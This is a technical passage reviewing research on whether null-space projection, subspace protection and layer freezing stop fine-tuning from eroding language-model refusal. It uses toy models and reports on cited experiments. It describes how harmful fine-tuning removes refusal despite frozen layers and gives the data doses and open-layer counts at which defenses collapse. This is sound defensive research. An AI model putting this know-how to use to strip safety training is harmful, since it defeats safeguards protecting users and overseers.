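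## Can training cause harm outside the protected subspace?

Protecting a subspace can fail in two ways. Harmless training can still move the weights in directions that matter for safety, either because the defender estimated those directions badly or because they shifted as the weights changed. Harmful training can also succeed through directions the defender did not protect.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmless training drifts into safety-relevant directions even when its first steps avoid them, and that null-space methods therefore protect only temporarily. Such drift is mathematically possible, but it does not defeat a projection that the provider enforces at every step.

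### Why the path can bend

The argument starts from the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to small changes in its weights. If Δ is the weight update written as one long list of numbers, the model's answers to safety prompts change by about

½ΔᵀFΔ

in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. An update of length 0.05 along a direction with eigenvalue 800 changes the answers by ½ × 800 × 0.05² = 1. The same update along a direction with eigenvalue 0.8 changes them by only 0.001. The directions with the largest eigenvalues span what Springer and colleagues call the sensitive subspace.

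They then assume three conditions:

1. Nearly all of the sensitivity lies in a few directions.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along those directions.
3. The fine-tuning loss is curved in such a way that following the first gradient turns later gradients toward them.

A toy model with two weights, x and y, meets all three. Both weights start at 0. The customer's task has the loss

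½(x − 1)² + γxy

and the safety loss is ½λy², so only y matters for safety. The slope of the task loss along y is γx, which is zero at the start. The first step therefore changes only x, and a defender who inspected it would see no danger.

As x grows, the slope along y grows with it. Early in training x ≈ t, where t is the training time, so the push on y is about −γt. Added up over time, this gives y ≈ −γt²/2. The safety loss is then

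½λ(γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 800, the formula reduces to t⁴, and the exact solution is as follows:

| Time | x | y | Safety loss | Fourth-power formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.011 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.037 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.114 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.305 | 37 | 256 |

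The fourth-power law describes only early training. Once x is close to 1, y moves at a nearly constant speed and the damage grows roughly with the square of time.

Drift can also start immediately. If the first gradient already has a component ε along y, that component moves y by εt, which exceeds the curved part until t = 2ε/γ. Nadaf found that the first step on ordinary chat points toward misaligned answers thousands of times more strongly than a random direction does, so real fine-tuning may not meet the second condition. This direct drift is also the easiest kind for a projection to remove.

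### What a projection does to the drift

If the provider removes the y component of every gradient in the toy model, y stays at zero and x still reaches 1, so the model learns the customer's task without any loss of safety. The curvature keeps pushing y, but the projection cancels the push at each step.

The fourth-power result doesn't apply here because its proof follows ordinary gradient descent, without projection. Springer and colleagues treat a null-space method as satisfying the second condition, which concerns only the first gradient, but null-space methods keep their constraint throughout training. Projecting only the first gradient would not help in the toy model, because that gradient has no y component to remove. Although GuardSpace computes its projector once and never updates it, Zhang and colleagues found that attack success stayed near zero over eight epochs.

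An exact null-space constraint also doesn't rely on the Fisher approximation, which is accurate only for small updates. When the constraint covers every trained matrix, it holds no matter how far the weights move or how the loss surface curves.

Drift can cause harm despite the projection only if the projection covers the wrong directions, which can happen when the sensitive directions are estimated badly. In the toy model, suppose the truly sensitive direction is tilted from y toward x by a small angle φ, but the provider still blocks y. Learning the task moves the weights by 1 along x, and the safety loss ends at ½λ·sin²φ. This loss is 0.12 for an error of 1 degree and 1.1 for an error of 3 degrees. The latter is about twice the damage that unprotected training had done by time 1. Precision therefore matters a great deal when λ is large, and estimates from gradients can be noisy, as Thomas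 found in pretraining.

### When the sensitive directions move

The other possibility is that the estimate is right at the start and becomes wrong later. Let the safety loss be

½λ(y − κx²)²

The safe weights now lie along a curved valley, y = κx². At the starting point the valley runs along x, so the provider correctly blocks movement in y. But as x grows, the valley curves away from the line y = 0, where the fixed projection keeps the weights. With κ = 0.05 and λ = 800, the safety loss reaches 1.0 at x = 1.

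If the provider re-estimates the direction when x is 0.5, the final loss falls to about 0.25. Ten evenly spaced estimates, counting the one at the start, reduce it to about 0.01. Springer and colleagues also write that projection fails unless the defender keeps updating it.

Some methods already update their subspace. *SafeAnchor* (2026) computes a safety subspace from the Fisher information of LoRA parameters and re-estimates it after training on each new subject area. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) projects every gradient and refreshes its subspace at a fixed interval of steps. It does this to protect general abilities during safety training, which is the reverse of a fine-tuning provider's problem, and attributes the remaining interference to refresh lag and gradient noise. In the curved valley example, the lag is the distance x travels between estimates.

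The valley can also bend in the same direction as the path. If κ = −γ/2, ordinary training follows the valley closely at first, and its damage grows only as t⁶, although all three conditions still hold. The published proof does not rule out such cases, because its error term is proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. An appendix extends the result to a sensitive subspace that turns, provided the curvature of the fine-tuning loss outweighs the turning. Springer and colleagues measured neither quantity in a real model, and they call the calculation for the third condition computationally prohibitive.

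Some evidence suggests that safety directions move in practice. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples steadily reduced how well its activations aligned with a reference set of refusal directions, and that this decline closely tracked the rise in successful attacks. A fixed projection would be out of date only if the refusal directions moved, but the result could also mean that they stayed in place and harmful requests stopped activating them.

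### What the experiments on drift measured

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. To check whether safety has a low-rank Fisher matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used a random projection to compress them to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix fell off sharply, but a matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100 whatever the answers are about, and they report no comparison with gradients for ordinary text.

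They also gave each finished update an overlap score by putting it into the formula ΔᵀFΔ, and compared the scores with a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5. The ratings after full fine-tuning were:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
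| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap score separated the bad advice and the harmful examples from the benign datasets, but it did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples, which were about as damaging as the bad advice. The math problems were also nearly as damaging to Qwen as the financial advice, even though the benign datasets scored much lower as a group. The score seems to follow the type of data more closely than the harm. Part of the difference in scores may come from the size of the updates, because doubling an update quadruples its score.

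With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. LoRA training on dialogue summaries or math problems left Llama's rating at 1.10, slightly below its starting value. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that degradation is inevitable.

None of these experiments tests the drift itself. Testing it would require measuring safety at many points during training to see whether the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, then repeating the run with a fixed projection and with one that the provider refreshes.

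### Filtering by the first gradient

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of drift in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They ranked harmless Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient matched a gradient from harmful data, then fully fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 examples that matched least. If damage came only from the first gradient, this selection should have prevented most of it.

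| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success before | After 100 random examples | After the 100 least-matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% |

The selection reduced the damage, but most of it remained. A second ranking method reduced the damage less, and did slightly worse than random selection for the model with the most safety training.

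These results fit the idea that an update can look safe at first and still end up in sensitive directions. A simpler possible explanation is that the training damaged the model in many directions at once, since it was aggressive enough to cut the standard model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 69% to 55% in 25 steps. The least-matching examples may also still push the model somewhat toward harm, because choosing the lowest-ranked examples doesn't remove the harmful component from each gradient.

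Whatever caused the damage after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. A provider worried only about safety loss from harmless fine-tuning may gain more from a short round of safety training afterward than from protecting a subspace.

### Sensitivity shifts toward the last layers

Guo and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed the "sharpness" of each weight matrix, which they defined as the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher information, with refusals as the target answers. Extra safety training had lowered sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

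This is direct evidence that the sensitive directions, or at least their relative importance, change during harmless training. A projector that ranked directions by their original sharpness could give the last layer too little protection.

But the rise in sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals as well as a cause. If a model refuses with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to its refusal score is 1 − p, and this measure of sharpness uses the square of that gradient. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the square rises from 0.0001 to 0.25, so a model that becomes less likely to refuse will look sharper even if nothing else changes. This doesn't explain why only the late layers sharpened, so the location of the rise is more informative than its size.

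Sensitivity to safety was also more concentrated than sensitivity to science questions. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue in each matrix made up an average of 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. This supports the first condition better than the test by Springer and colleagues does, because it includes a comparison.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layers control the switch from refusing to complying. Their main evidence is that copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the damaged model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal at the first token of the answer. But the final activation carries the result of every earlier layer, and the model computes its next-token scores directly from it, so copying it should restore nearly all of that preference no matter which layers are damaged.

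Nadaf measured curvature for persona shifts instead of refusal, using the eight-dimensional core built from the weight updates of three misaligned models. A behavioral loss curved 6.92 times as much in this core as in a matched random one. The curvature was also concentrated in fewer directions, with a participation ratio of 3.55 out of 8, compared with 7.12 for the random core. None of the directions was flat. The loss grew with distance to the power of 2.001, as it does around an ordinary minimum, while the same procedure gave a power of 4.00 for a deliberately flattened test case. A flat loss therefore doesn't explain why the persona shifts easily.

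The persona core has about seven times as much curvature as the random core, so an update in it can be about 2.6 times shorter than a random-core update and change the loss as much. But a factor of seven falls far short of what the first condition requires. Seven random groups of eight directions would together have as much curvature as the persona core, and the weight space has room for many more. If the random core is typical, most of the model's sensitivity lies outside the persona core. The measurement covers one 14-billion-parameter model and a different kind of harm, so it doesn't settle the question for refusal.

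### Freezing the layers that carry refusal

Harmful training that works without the protected directions is harder to defend against than drift, which moves a model into sensitive directions. Lee and colleagues protected whole layers to test whether such training is possible.

They first located refusal in six chat models from four families. They ran the original and damaged versions of each model on the same text and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth (layer 15 or 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the set of runs), so the layers up to that depth looked like the ones to protect.

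They then froze all of those layers and repeated the attack with LoRA and 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. Each range covers three runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack with layers frozen | Unsafe answers: nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Control layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
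| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

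Refusal almost disappeared in every model, so training can remove it without changing the located layers. Freezing those layers still made the answers less harmful, and did so more than freezing the control layers, but the refusal rate doesn't capture this benefit. The share of answers that neither refused nor counted as unsafe rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these answers contained an explicit legal or ethical warning.

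Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen gave the same result for refusal. A published defense that freezes a band of middle layers did no better. Refusal after the attack was at most 19% on the four models for which its developers had reported a band. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model worked about as well.

### Where the damage went

When Lee and colleagues repeated the search on the Llama model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusal returned at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. Restoring the activations at layers 18, 21 or 24 had little effect. In the other five models, the depth at which refusal returned moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen layers. When they froze only layers 0 to 5 of Llama, refusal still returned at layer 15, so the damage moved only when the freeze reached its usual location.

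Training around the frozen weights also produced a smaller update overall. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the norm of the whole update fell to 0.55 times that of the unrestricted attack, although the average change in each open matrix rose to 1.57 times its earlier value. This is compatible with the earlier formula for blocked gradients, in which a block makes the shortest harmful update longer, because ordinary training doesn't minimize the length of the update. The unrestricted attack evidently included many unnecessary changes.

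Leaving even a few layers open to training can be enough to cause harm. With only the first four layers open, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models, and 50% to 95% of answers were unsafe. A defense that protects a band of middle layers leaves those early layers exposed. With only the last four open, refusal fell sharply in five of the six models, but the answers were often harmless. In Llama, 70% to 75% were unsafe, while in Tulu, Qwen and the two OLMo models, at most 28% were. Changes near the output seem to remove the wording of a refusal more easily than they produce useful answers to harmful requests.

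These results are strong evidence against assuming that a defense should protect the place where refusal can be restored. They are weaker evidence about a subspace that extends through every layer. Freezing blocked every direction in the protected layers and none in the rest, so the attack could always train at least one layer without restriction, whereas GuardSpace restricts all the matrices it trains. The random rank-one test did restrict every layer, and training still produced harm, but the test blocked random directions instead of the ones harmful training tends to use.

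### Small amounts of harmful data

Freezing worked much better when the training data contained few harmful examples. With layers 0 to 17 of Llama frozen, refusal held up after training on ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. Lee and colleagues also trained on sets of 100 mostly harmless examples. When 5% were harmful, the refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned the customer's task. At 15%, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%.

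At low doses of harmful data, freezing the located layers also preserved more refusal on average than freezing the control layers in all four models tested, so the choice of layers mattered. This makes freezing a reasonable precaution for a provider whose customers may have a few harmful examples in their data by accident. It gives little protection against a customer who can add more, and attackers who know how a defense works are generally even more successful.
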